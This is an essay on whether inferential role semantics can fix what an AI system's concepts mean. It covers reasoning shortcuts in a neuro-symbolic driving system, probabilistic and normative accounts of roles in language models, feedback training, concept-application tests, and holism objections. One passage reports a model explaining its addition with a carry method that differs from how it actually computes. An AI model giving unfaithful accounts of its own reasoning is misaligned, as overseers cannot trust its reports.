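# Does a richer inferential role fix what an AI's concepts mean?

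## What would it take to fix the meaning of an AI's concept?

Inferential role semantics holds that a word or concept means what it does because of the inferences it takes part in, which link it to the claims that lead to it and the claims that follow from it. Philosophers developed the theory to explain human language and thought, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* credits Wilfrid Sellars with the first systematic version. The theory also matters to engineers who train AI systems on many tasks and want the concepts that form inside a system, whether of a red light or of harm, to mean what people mean by those words. If inferences fix meaning, training a system on more of them should leave less room for its concepts to mean something else.

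### A car that stops for the wrong reason

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must decide from a dashcam picture whether to stop or go. A neural network uses the picture to set three switches, which the engineers have named "red light", "green light" and "pedestrian". A fixed logical rule then turns the switches into an action, and the car stops if "red light" or "pedestrian" is on. Computer scientists call such systems neuro-symbolic because they use a neural network for perception and explicit rules for reasoning.

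A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, the network computes an output for an example, a formula scores how far the output is from the right answer, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts each number slightly to lower the score. A training task consists of the inputs, the right answers and the scoring formula. In the car's task, the inputs are pictures and the right answers are actions. Nobody labels which pictures contain a red light, because such labels are expensive to collect. The switches are part of the network's internal representation, which is the activity an input produces on the way to the output. Training affects the switches only through the actions they lead to, and their names have no effect on training.

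So the network can end up with the wrong switches and still get every action right. Here are two ways for that to happen, next to what the engineers intended:

| What is on the road | Intended switches | Merged switches | Swapped switches | Action in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | none | go |
| Red light only | red light | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
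| Both | both | red light | both | stop |

The rule excludes some mistakes. If pedestrians set off no switch at all, the car would drive at them, the score would get worse, and training would correct the fault. But merging and swapping don't worsen the score, and more pictures would not rule them out, because the table already covers every combination of red light and pedestrian.

The problem appears when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. There, only the "pedestrian" switch can stop the vehicle. If the switches are merged, that switch never comes on, so the ambulance keeps driving when a person is in the road. If they are swapped, the ambulance stops at an empty crossing and drives at a lone pedestrian.

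Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the network gets the right answers on the training task by using the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the research, describes some less dramatic problems. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would be "red light". An engineer who formally verified that the car always stops for pedestrians would have proved something about a mislabelled concept. And if the engineers later added a rule about stop signs, the network might classify those as red lights too.

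### Concept, content and inferential role

Each switch in the car is a very simple concept. A concept is a reusable component of thought that a thinker or system applies to some things and not others, and uses to reach further conclusions. Its content is what it is about, which determines the things it correctly applies to. The engineers wanted a switch whose content was *red light*.

A concept's inferential role is the pattern of inferences to and from the thoughts in which it occurs. The encyclopedia's example for words is "brother". Understanding it means being ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". The example for concepts is *vixen*, whose role includes the inferences from "x is a female fox" to "x is a vixen" and from "x is a vixen" to "x is a mammal". On the simplest version of inferential role semantics, a complete list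 of such inferences gives the meaning of the word or concept.

Paul Boghossian's *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?* (1993) starts from the total inferential role of a sentence, which is all the inferences it can contribute to. A word's total role is its contribution to the total roles of the sentences it appears in. Inferential role semantics is the view that something built out of this total role makes the word mean what it does. "Something" is deliberately vague, since it could be the whole role or a selected part, and Boghossian remarked that nobody had come close to specifying it plausibly.

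One argument for tying meaning to inferential role is that a device can respond to its surroundings without understanding anything. A thermostat reacts reliably to temperature, and one could build a gadget that reacts just as reliably to red things. Few people would credit the gadget with the concept *red*. It seems to lack the inferences that go with the concept, such as that a red thing is coloured and not blue. A second argument is that people can use two terms for the same stuff differently. Someone can accept that table salt dissolves while doubting that sodium chloride does. The terms' shared reference can't explain this, but a difference in their inferential roles can.

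Versions of the theory differ over whether perception and action belong to the role, and this matters in the car example. If only moves from thought to thought count, "red light" and "pedestrian" have exactly the same role, since each leads only to "stop". Nothing in that role makes one switch about lights and the other about people. If perception counts as well, the role includes the pictures that turn a switch on. The merged switch then has a definite role, but it is the role of a concept like *red light or pedestrian*, so its meaning would be settled but would differ from its label.

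### Why more inferences should fix more meaning

The stop rule gives the concepts only a meagre inferential role, and the obvious remedy is to enrich it. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest adding the rule that "red light" and "green light" are never on together. If the training pictures include pedestrians in front of green lights and the "green light" switch works properly, merged and swapped switches both break the new rule, so training will discourage them.

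More generally, each required inference rules out any candidate content for a concept that would make that inference come out wrong. Adding inferences can rule out more candidates but can't bring any back. Marconato and colleagues made the same point about machine learning in 2023, writing that training one network on several tasks that share concepts "leaves less room for unintended semantics".

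But more than one candidate can remain. A flexible enough network can satisfy the new traffic-light rule and keep its merged "red light" switch if it also turns "green light" off whenever a pedestrian appears. Every action is still right, and the two lights never show together because the error in "green light" keeps the error in "red light" from breaking the rule. At least in small cases, one can count how many wrong concepts remain after each added task.

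Daniel Dennett thought that surviving rival readings would be vanishingly rare at the scale of a whole language. In an exchange with Alex Rosenberg, quoted in the blog post *on the nature of purpose*, he compares interpretation to a crossword. Composing even a small puzzle with two different solutions takes great effort, and producing two equally good but conflicting translators for everything people have ever said would be incomparably harder. This is a good reason to expect few rival readings of a rich role. It is weaker against rivals that come from a regularity in the role itself. The car's rule has two readings, though nobody designed it to, because "or" works the same in both directions.

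A philosophical tradition going back to W. V. Quine is more pessimistic than Dennett. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, its conclusion is that there can never be one uniquely correct way of determining what a speaker means and believes. This is partly because any record of use is finite. Someone who has so far said "blue" of all and only blue things might mean *blue*, but the record fits equally well with *blue until the year 2146 and green thereafter*. Counting what the speaker would say in other circumstances rules out some of these odd readings, but it creates a new difficulty because what people would say includes the mistakes they would make.

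How much enriching a role affects meaning also depends on how much of the role matters. Atomists hold that each word's meaning is independent of every other's, so "cat" might mean cats because of a causal link to cats, whatever else the speaker believes. Molecularists tie a word's meaning to a few others, as "kill" is tied to "cause" and "die". Holists hold that all the meanings in a language depend on one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) illustrates how quickly this dependence spreads with a chain from "squirrel" to "animal" to "koala" to "Australia". Inferential role semantics leans towards holism unless someone can say which inferences count towards meaning, and critics object that under holism hardly any two people mean the same thing by a word. Holism would also be awkward for an AI in training, because each new task would both narrow what the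 system's concepts could mean and change what they do mean.

### Four things that "fixing the meaning" could be

People who hope that training will fix a concept's meaning may be hoping for any of four different results, and the car example shows that some of these can occur without the others.

*Determination* means that only one content is compatible with the role. The stop rule alone does not achieve this, as the table shows. Marconato and colleagues show more generally that if a rule gives the same answer for different settings of the switches, a sufficiently flexible network can score perfectly with the wrong settings, even on unlimited data.

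*Convergence* means that separately trained systems end up with the same or similar representations. This can happen without determination. Suppose ten cars are trained on the same pictures, and networks learn to lump pedestrians with red lights a little more easily than to tell them apart. All ten might then merge the two, even though the rule would equally have allowed the intended switches. So the overview warns that agreement between networks does not prove the absence of a shortcut. Disagreement is more informative, and one method it describes trains a small group of networks, typically five to ten, to differ from one another and treats the concepts they disagree about as suspect.

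Rules can also determine a concept's content without making networks converge. Suppose the engineers found enough rules to exclude every content except the intended one. Any two cars that obeyed all the rules perfectly would apply "red light" to the same scenes. But one car's network might encode that judgment in a single unit while another's spread it over hundreds, and a third car might get stuck in training and never obey the rules.

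A system's concept *matches* the one people intended if both apply to the same cases, in new situations as well as in training. The ten merged cars converge without matching. A single car that learned the intended switches would match, whatever the other nine did. Determination does not guarantee a match either, because if perception counts towards the role, the merged switch may have exactly one content that differs from the intended one.

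On real driving scenes, a system can predict actions fairly well even when its concepts match the intended ones poorly. In 2023 Marconato and colleagues trained a neuro-symbolic system to predict four actions through 21 concepts. They scored it with F1, which runs here from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The system scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. When they also trained it directly on concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. Leaving the concepts unsupervised therefore caused a good part of the shortfall in the concept score, but not all of it.

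Part of the remaining problem is the standard itself. According to *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), this dataset's annotators marked pedestrians as present when they made the car stop. In one picture, people are crossing in plain view, but a red light also requires the car to stop, and the label records no pedestrian. A network that detected every person on the road would lose points against labels like these. We have to settle which concept was intended before we can ask whether the network's concept matches it, and even for "pedestrian" that takes some work.

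*Guidance* means that the concept affects what the system does. In the car described so far, the rule computes the action from the switches, so a merged "red light" switch affects the car's action every time it comes on, even though it lacks match. Match without guidance can occur in a design known as the Semantic Loss, where the network outputs the switches and the action side by side, and the rule is used only during training, to penalize disagreement between them. On the road, the network produces the action directly, so even if the switches were right in every scene, flipping "pedestrian" by hand would not change what the car did.

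Someone who wants to rely on an AI's concept of harm needs that concept to match the human one and to guide what the AI does. If inferential role semantics is true, it shows at most that a concept's inferential role determines its meaning. Comparisons between trained networks measure how far their concepts converge. Establishing any one of these four things doesn't establish another without further argument or evidence.

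It is not yet clear how much of the car's problem carries over to large models trained on huge amounts of text and images. Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that such training separates elementary concepts like colour and shape, because a model has to fit many different captions to many pictures. But they also cite findings that these models misidentify some basic visual concepts, and they leave open whether reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense affect them. The existing theory describes systems with named switches and a written rule, which language models don't have.

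## What is the inferential role of a concept in a language model, and is there just one?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Any inferential roles it has must lie in those probabilities or in the internal activity that produces them. Philosophers have defined inferential role in several ways, and where to look for it in the model depends on the definition.

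### What the main versions count as a role

Sellars argued that language can't do without material inferences, which are ordinary inferences that are good without help from formal logic. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give his example of the step from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit". A logician may want to add the premise that all apples are fruit before accepting this step. Sellars also distinguished several senses of "means". For instance, the French word "cheval" means *horse* as a translation, but it also connotes having four legs. According to Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, inferential role is mainly a theory of the translation sense, on which two words translate each other if they play the same part in their languages.

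In a passage reproduced in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Gilbert Harman says that words get their meanings from the contents of thoughts, thoughts get their contents from the concepts that make them up, and concepts get their contents from their role in a person's psychology. That role includes perception and action. A concept is the concept *red* partly because it is involved in seeing red things, and another is the concept *danger* partly because of how it affects action.

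Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, calls Harman's roles "long-armed" and prefers short-armed ones that stop at the skin, with a separate component of meaning to handle reference. On his account, a conceptual role is a causal role with most of the detail left out. He compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causes and effects that bear on human dining, not everything herring do. Similarly, a symbol's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that matter for reasoning, deciding and the like. Two people's concepts need not differ just because one person takes longer to draw the same conclusion.

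Like Boghossian, Block derives a word's role from the roles of sentences, because hypotheses, claims and arguments come in sentences. Suppose a mind stores its thoughts as strings of symbols, and one of them is FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" because of how the string interacts with others:

- If FELIX IS A CAT is also present, the mind tends to add FELIX IS AN ANIMAL.
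- If FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL is present, the mind tends to add FELIX IS NOT A CAT, and to keep FELIX IS A CAT out.
- If the question IS FELIX AN ANIMAL? comes up, the mind tends to start looking for FELIX IS A CAT.

The arrow's role is what it contributes in this way to every string in which it occurs. The same procedure gives "cat" a role, but a much messier one, because thoughts about cats lead to many different conclusions. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not, do they share a concept? Block said that the crucial question for the theory was when two roles are the same, and he left it open. He guessed that degrees of similarity along many dimensions would replace sameness of meaning.

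Robert Brandom's version of inferential role concerns the inferences people ought to make. In Arai and Tsugawa's account, someone who makes an assertion takes on commitments, and other speakers keep score of what each person is committed and entitled to. Calling an apple green rules out also calling it red. Someone with twenty dollars may conclude that they can buy a twenty-dollar paperback, although strict logic would require further premises about a bookshop within reach. In Brandom's view, this inference is good because the community endorses it. A habit of making the inference would not make it good, because that would erase the difference between what people do and what is correct. For example, a gambler who always concludes from a run of reds that black is due is still not entitled to that conclusion.

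### Reading Field's probabilities off a language model

Hartry Field's definition, from 1977, looks made for language models. As Block reports it, two sentences share a conceptual role exactly when they are equally probable in the light of any other sentence. In symbols, A and B have the same role for a thinker if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C,

where P is the thinker's degree of belief. Take someone who doesn't know that Cicero and Tully were the same man. On learning that Cicero gave a speech yesterday, this person becomes more confident of "Cicero orates" but not of "Tully orates". The two sentences therefore have different roles for this person, even though they are about the same man.

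A common objection is that no human could keep track of all these probabilities. Harman calculated that thirty pieces of evidence would require a billion of them, roughly one for each combination. A language model doesn't store such a list, but it can compute an entry when needed. The probability of a sentence given some preceding text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given that text and the sentence's earlier tokens. So for any sentence and context, we can compute a number that resembles the one in Field's definition.

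The probability a model gives a sentence differs from a degree of belief in it, though. Suppose a sentence has twelve tokens and the model assigns each one a probability of 0.2 given the tokens before it. The whole sentence then has a probability of about four in a billion. The model isn't thereby treating the sentence as almost certainly false, since the sentence's negation may be just as improbable. A coherent thinker's degrees of belief in a claim and its negation add up to 1, but the probabilities of the two sentences don't, because they share the total with every other string that might have come next.

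Length and style also affect a sentence's probability. "He died" and "He passed away" would rarely have exactly equal probabilities in every context, so hardly any two sentences would share a role if Field's test were applied literally. A model can also assign a high probability to a false sentence because someone is likely to write it. For example, "the Earth is flat" is a likely continuation of "The Flat Earth Society maintains that", even though it is false.

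Asking the model a yes-or-no question about each claim and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would fix some of this, since the answers would be the same length for every claim. But the probabilities would still depend on how the question is worded and which character the model is playing in the conversation, and further training on human preferences would change them too. Researchers have also looked inside models for something closer to an estimate of truth, but that raises its own difficulties. Field's idea can still define a real, measurable role for sentences based on how a model uses them, but that role is not a record of what the model believes.

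Block had another reservation, which applies to any definition based on what a thinker actually does. People commit the gambler's fallacy, so if a concept's inferential role is how people actually reason with it, the fallacy is part of that role. We could define the role by some idealised practice instead, but then we need to say which departures from it are mere errors. Block declined to choose, partly because he wasn't sure what to say. The choice is hard to avoid with language models, because they make errors that a person with the same concept would be unlikely to make.

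### Outputs, mechanisms and geometry

Block describes a computer that accepts and displays decimal numbers but calculates in binary. Someone types 3 + 4, the machine converts the numbers to 11 and 100, its circuits produce 111, and the display shows 7. One could describe the role of "+" in this machine from outside, by listing which inputs lead to which displays, or from inside, by following what the circuits do. If a second machine looked up every answer in a stored table, "+" would have the same role in both machines as described from outside, but a different role in each as described from inside.

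For a language model, the outside description of a word like "harm" would specify which sentences containing it become more or less probable after which texts. Field's definition yields something like this, as do most tests of what models can do. The inside description would trace the activity that the word sets off in the network and how that activity affects later activity and the output. To establish it, researchers have to change the activity and see what else changes, and Block's definition calls for this sort of evidence. He distinguished a system that merely simulates a Chinese speaker's thinking, by working out what such a speaker would say, from one in which Chinese symbols interact as they do in a Chinese speaker's head. His theory implies that the system of interacting symbols understands Chinese, but doesn't imply that the simulation does.

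A popular third candidate for the role is a concept's position in the geometry of the model's representations. At each stage of processing, the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites work by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained only on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space. It also cites findings that word representations line up along scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous.

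A position in a model's representation space has no consequences until another part of the network uses it, so the geometry of that space is not itself the inferential role, though it is comparatively easy to measure. An example from Block helps here, although he devised it to show that syntax depends on the system that reads it. Given the string CDAOTG, a device that reads only the odd-numbered letters gets CAT, and a device that reads only the even-numbered ones gets DOG. The string alone doesn't determine which word a device will get. Similarly, researchers may find a safe-to-dangerous scale in a model's representations that no later step of the computation uses.

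Researchers also have to choose which point to measure. Arai and Tsugawa note that modern models represent "bank" differently in text about rivers and text about finance. This helps tell the two meanings apart, but it also means that each word has many points. A researcher who wants a single position for a concept has to decide which occurrences to group together before measuring anything.

### Can text alone supply the roles?

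A sceptic may doubt that a system trained on text has any meanings at all, whichever candidate one prefers. Piantadosi and Hill were replying to two such sceptics, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. If the octopus suddenly has to pick out a coconut, knowing which words go with "coconut" won't help. Bender and Koller concluded that no amount of skill at predicting text can give a model the reference to things that meaning requires.

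Piantadosi and Hill answer that this assumes that reference gives words their meaning. People understand "justice", and even "aphid-sized accordion", without any object to point to. For many everyday words, knowing the usual objects isn't the main part of understanding the word. People can recognise a glass stamp, or an electronic tag that goes inside the envelope, as a postage stamp, though nobody considered either when learning the term. Both count as stamps roughly because one pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. Block made a related point about his first physics course. He learned how new terms such as "force" and "mass" related to one another and to some old ones, and how to use them to get the right numbers, without ever learning definitions in words he already had.

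Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains such roles because people's concepts helped produce it, much as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They also draw an analogy with mathematics, where one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from measurements of a single quantity over time. They use it to argue that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from text, and don't claim that text meets the conditions for such a reconstruction. A more concrete case is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the structure of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet its predictions often leave the right kind of gap for one in the right place, with the surrounding parts of the protein arranged as if the ion were there.

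In their view, the octopus is like people who didn't know that water is H₂O. Those people had a meaning for "water", and chemistry later enriched it. Rapaport similarly holds that a single isolated belief is still a belief, but that each belief means more as more beliefs join its network.

Harman's theory gives some reason to doubt that failing to recognise a coconut is like not knowing some chemistry. If seeing red things is part of what makes a concept the concept *red*, then a purely text-trained "red" lacks something that nearly every sighted person's concept has. On Block's theory, the octopus could have the whole internal role, and its missing link to coconuts would be a matter of reference. So the two sides can agree on everything the octopus can do and still disagree about whether to call it meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half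 of language-processing researchers accepted that training on text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language. Many models now train on images as well, so the octopus represents them less accurately.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that if meaning comes from how internal states relate to one another, we have to examine a model's internal states to learn what it means by a word. We can't infer this from its architecture, training data or training objective. This means we shouldn't dismiss models because they "only predict the next word", or credit them with human concepts because they learned from human writing.

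### Human feedback as a source of norms

Arai and Tsugawa defend a Brandomian reading of inferential roles in language models. A model learns the step from "apple" to "fruit" from many examples of people using the words, rather than from programmed rules of logic, and they take this to be material inference of the kind Sellars described. It is harder to account for the *ought* in Brandom's theory, because a network's tendencies show only what it does, not what it should do.

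Their answer is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model to score well with it. For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, training the reward model r means minimising the average of

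−ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is a function that turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the two responses score equally, the loss is about 0.69, and it falls towards zero as the preferred response pulls ahead. Arai and Tsugawa interpret a low rating as a sanction, like the disapproval with which a community corrects a speaker, and they hold that models and people together settle which outputs count as correct.

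The formula shows that little of Brandom's scorekeeping reaches the reward model, which receives only which response people preferred. A rater who rejects an answer for a bad inference gives the same signal as one who rejects it for being rude. A human speaker who makes a bad inference, by contrast, can ask what was wrong with it and then defend or withdraw the claim. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge other gaps. Brandom's inferences connect whole propositions, while a network processes continuous quantities, and Brandom reserves the use of concepts for rational beings, a status that models may or may not have.

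Arai and Tsugawa also point out that people could easily change what a model is disposed to say. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to say so. They take this as evidence that models don't represent the world. For anyone who wants to rely on a model's concept of harm, it also raises the question of whose corrections the norms come from, since different raters could have trained the model into a different practice.

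The two defences of meaning in models thus attribute different roles to the same system. Piantadosi and Hill find the role in relations among internal states, while Arai and Tsugawa find it in a practice that includes people. If all these roles matched for every concept, it wouldn't matter much which we chose.

### When a correct definition comes with incorrect use

Sceptics have long suspected that how a model defines a term doesn't agree with how it applies the term. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, mentions Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun's comparison of language models to students who imitate their professors' jargon without understanding it. One can test for this by checking whether someone who defines a term correctly can also apply it.

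*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The models had to define each concept, classify examples of it, generate an example, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. Their definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model misapplied the concepts it had defined correctly, which they called the potemkin rate, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The rate averaged 55% for classification and 40% each for generation and editing.

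Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 100% correspond to guessing. A rate of 55% therefore means that the models misclassified somewhat more than a quarter of the examples, which is still a lot for concepts they had just defined correctly. In one case, GPT-4o explained that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

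The percentages describe models from 2024 and early 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced, but the kind of failure matters more than its frequency. We can describe a model that defines a rhyme scheme correctly and then breaks it in at least three ways. It might have one concept with a strange role that includes the mistakes. It might have the right concept and slip when applying it, as people sometimes break a grammatical rule they know. Or "rhyme" might have one role when the model explains poetry and another when it writes poetry.

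Mancoridis and colleagues tested models for inconsistency by asking each one to produce an example or non-example of a concept, then asking it separately whether its output was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while some other models scored close to 0. So learning from text did not inevitably produce fragmentation, even in models of that time. GPT-4o's high score fits the idea of two roles, but frequent slips in using a single concept could also produce it. We can't tell which explanation is right from the answers alone, because a model could give the same answer by misapplying one concept or by correctly applying another.

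A language model can learn a fact in one direction without being able to retrieve it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" and then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Similarly, GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. The models' use of "is" lacked an inference that every competent speaker would treat as trivial.

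But the failure depended on where the model got the fact. When "A is B" appeared in the text it was currently reading, it could infer "B is A". Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed the contrast in 2025 in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, where their models handled reversals much better when the facts were in the prompt than after ordinary training on them. Having a model first write out what follows from the facts, and adding those conclusions to the training text, closed much of the gap. The reversal curse is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concept of identity. It suggests that the inferences a model can draw with a concept can differ between facts it learned in training and facts in its prompt.

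### Shared features across languages

Evidence from inside the network points to more unity than these tests do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for parts of the network from units called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas or smallness. They traced which features activated which others on a given prompt, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

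Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, largely the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity for "small" with activity for "hot", the model produced a word for "cold" in each language. This is close to what Sellars's idea of translation would lead us to look for. The English and French words have the same role partly because they activate many of the same features, much as Block's decimal numerals share a role with the binary numerals used internally. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

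The same researchers found shared mechanisms in inferences with more than one step. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The internal representation of Texas had the sort of role Block described, because Dallas led to it, it led to Austin, and changing it changed the conclusion. Outputs alone could not have shown this, because a model that had memorised the link from Dallas to Austin would have given the same answer.

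These are selected cases. The researchers estimate that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same study includes a clear example of one concept having two different roles. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out its last digit, then combined them to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Both the answer and the explanation are correct arithmetic. But "plus" has one set of connections when the model adds and another when it explains addition, so anyone who relied on the explanation would be wrong about how the model adds.

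## Which inferences fix the meaning, if any do?

Suppose researchers had a complete record of the inferences Maya makes with the word "toad". To work out from this record what she means by the word, an inferential role theorist has to say which of the inferences fix its meaning. The inference from "toad" to "animal" seems to be one of them, but the inference some people make from "toad" to "causes warts" does not, because it rests on a false belief about toads. Fodor and Lepore argued in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991) and *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) that the theory needs to distinguish these two kinds of inference but has no acceptable way to do so.

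The traditional answer is that analytic inferences fix meaning and synthetic ones don't. An analytic inference, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried", is good because of the meanings of its words alone, while a synthetic inference also depends on the facts. Quine attacked the distinction in 1951, partly because philosophers explained analyticity in terms of sameness of meaning and vice versa. Many philosophers concluded that the distinction has no principled basis. Counting only logical inferences would avoid the problem but would leave far too little to fix meaning. As Fodor and Lepore observed in *Brandom's Burdens* (2001), logic alone can't distinguish "that's a cat" from "that's a mat".

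### The slide from some inferences to all of them

Without analytic inferences, inferential role semantics seems to lead to holism. Fodor and Lepore set out the reasoning like this:

1. An expression's inferential relations make up at least part of its meaning.
2. No principled distinction separates the relations that make up its meaning from those that don't.
3. So all of its inferential relations make up its meaning.

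Now suppose Maya believes that toads cause warts, learns that they don't, and changes no other belief. Whether "toad" still means the same to her depends on which inferences count:

| What makes up the meaning of "toad" | Meaning after Maya drops the belief | Does she now deny what she used to believe? |
|---|---|---|
| Every inference with the word (holism) | different | no |
| A few inferences, such as the one to "animal" (molecularism) | the same, unless the wart inference is one of the few | yes |
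| A link between the word and toads (atomism) | the same | yes |

Under holism the change also spreads to "wart" and from there to other words. Strictly speaking, Maya hasn't changed her mind, because there is no single claim she used to accept and now rejects. She can't disagree with a neighbour who still believes that toads cause warts, since the neighbour means something else by the sentence. They can't tell each other anything new either, because they would share meanings only if they already shared every belief.

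The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on holism, if Maya infers something she didn't already believe, the words in her conclusion no longer mean what they meant in her premises, so the inference isn't valid. Holism also causes a problem for psychology. We expect thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them to try to drink from it, but this generalisation is only useful if many people can have that belief.

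Fodor and Lepore thought a convinced holist might accept these results, and they didn't offer them as a proof that holism is false. They also distrusted the slippery slope argument itself, because such arguments often lead from true premises to false conclusions. For example, there is no principled line between hills and mountains, but it doesn't follow that every hill is a mountain.

A holist could reply that Quine questioned whether there is a boundary at all, not just whether it is sharp. If the inferences to "animal" and "causes warts" don't differ in any way that could matter to meaning, and one of them counts, then the other must count too. But Quine's arguments don't show that there is no such difference. The two inferences differ, for instance, in how many people accept them and in how much else Maya would have to rethink if she gave them up. We still lack a reason to think that one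 of these differences is the one that matters for meaning.

Michael Devitt defends molecularism against the slide into holism. On his view, a few inferences can make up a word's meaning even if nobody can know, just by thinking about the word, that those inferences are good. This removes one reason to be suspicious of analytic inferences, since much of the hostility to them was really hostility to knowledge that needs no evidence. The position is coherent, but it doesn't tell us which inferences make up the meaning. In *Brandom Beleaguered*, Fodor and Lepore (2007) agreed that a workable molecularism would solve many of the theory's problems, but said that every version they knew used analyticity to pick out the inferences that count.

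The slide also has a gap even if every inference helps to fix meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the things that determine a meaning can change without changing the meaning. In an election, every vote helps to determine the winner, but one voter can usually switch sides without changing the result. If meaning is similar, all of Maya's beliefs about toads help to determine what she means by "toad", and she can drop the one about warts and still mean the same thing.

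If a word's meaning is its total inferential role, then any change in the role changes the meaning. The instability objection is therefore much stronger against this theory than against one on which the role only fixes the meaning. A theorist who takes the second option must explain how roles fix meanings, including which changes in a role leave the meaning the same.

### Attempts to keep meanings stable

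Other replies accept holism and look for something that stays the same when beliefs change. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, divides content into narrow and wide. Maya's narrow content for "toad" depends on all her inferences, so it changes when she drops the belief. Her wide content, which concerns what the sentence requires of the world, stays the same, so she can still contradict her earlier self. This is a good answer to the problem about disagreement, but it relies on reference, which inferential role doesn't supply. Block was even willing to take the account of reference from Fodor, who thought that a causal or informational link to dogs makes "dog" mean *dog*.

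Brandom's norms could keep meanings stable without relying on reference, because the inferences people *should* make change less than the ones they do make. Maya should never have inferred "causes warts" from "toad", so losing that inference doesn't change what she means by "toad". And if the norms belong to the community, she and her neighbour can mean the same thing despite their different beliefs.

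Fodor and Lepore replied that this replaces the question of which inferences count with the question of which norms count. If one person thinks we may infer "animal" from "dog" and another doesn't, they disagree about norms as well as inferences. Someone would have to explain why this disagreement doesn't change the meaning of "dog".

Suppose instead that the relevant norms are objective, so that neither person's opinion settles them. Brandom, following Sellars, says the inference from "lightning is seen now" to "thunder will be heard soon" helps give these words their content. But that inference is reliable because of the laws of meteorology, and nobody knows all such facts about the world. Fodor and Lepore said that if grasping a concept meant mastering every correct inference with it, only God would have any concepts.

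Which inferences are correct can also change while meanings stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of inferring from "this is gold" that it is worth less per ounce than platinum. A rise in the gold price can make that inference bad, but it shouldn't stop anyone from understanding what people said about gold the week before. Community norms have a similar weakness, since experts change some of their beliefs every day. Norms can explain why Maya's private mistake about toads doesn't affect the meaning of the word, but they don't explain why a word keeps its meaning when the facts or the experts' opinions change, unless someone can separate the norms that belong to its meaning from the rest.

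### Brown cows and the inconsistent triad

Fodor and Lepore regarded instability as an old problem. Their new argument was that one can't hold all three of these views together:

- *Inferential role semantics:* the meaning of an expression is its inferential role.
- *Compositionality:* the meaning of a complex expression is a function of the meanings of its parts and its syntax.
- *No analyticity:* no inference is good because of meaning alone.

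They treated compositionality as non-negotiable because it explains how people can understand new sentences. It also explains why a language that can express "John loves Mary" can express "Mary loves John", because both sentences use the same parts and the same ways of combining them.

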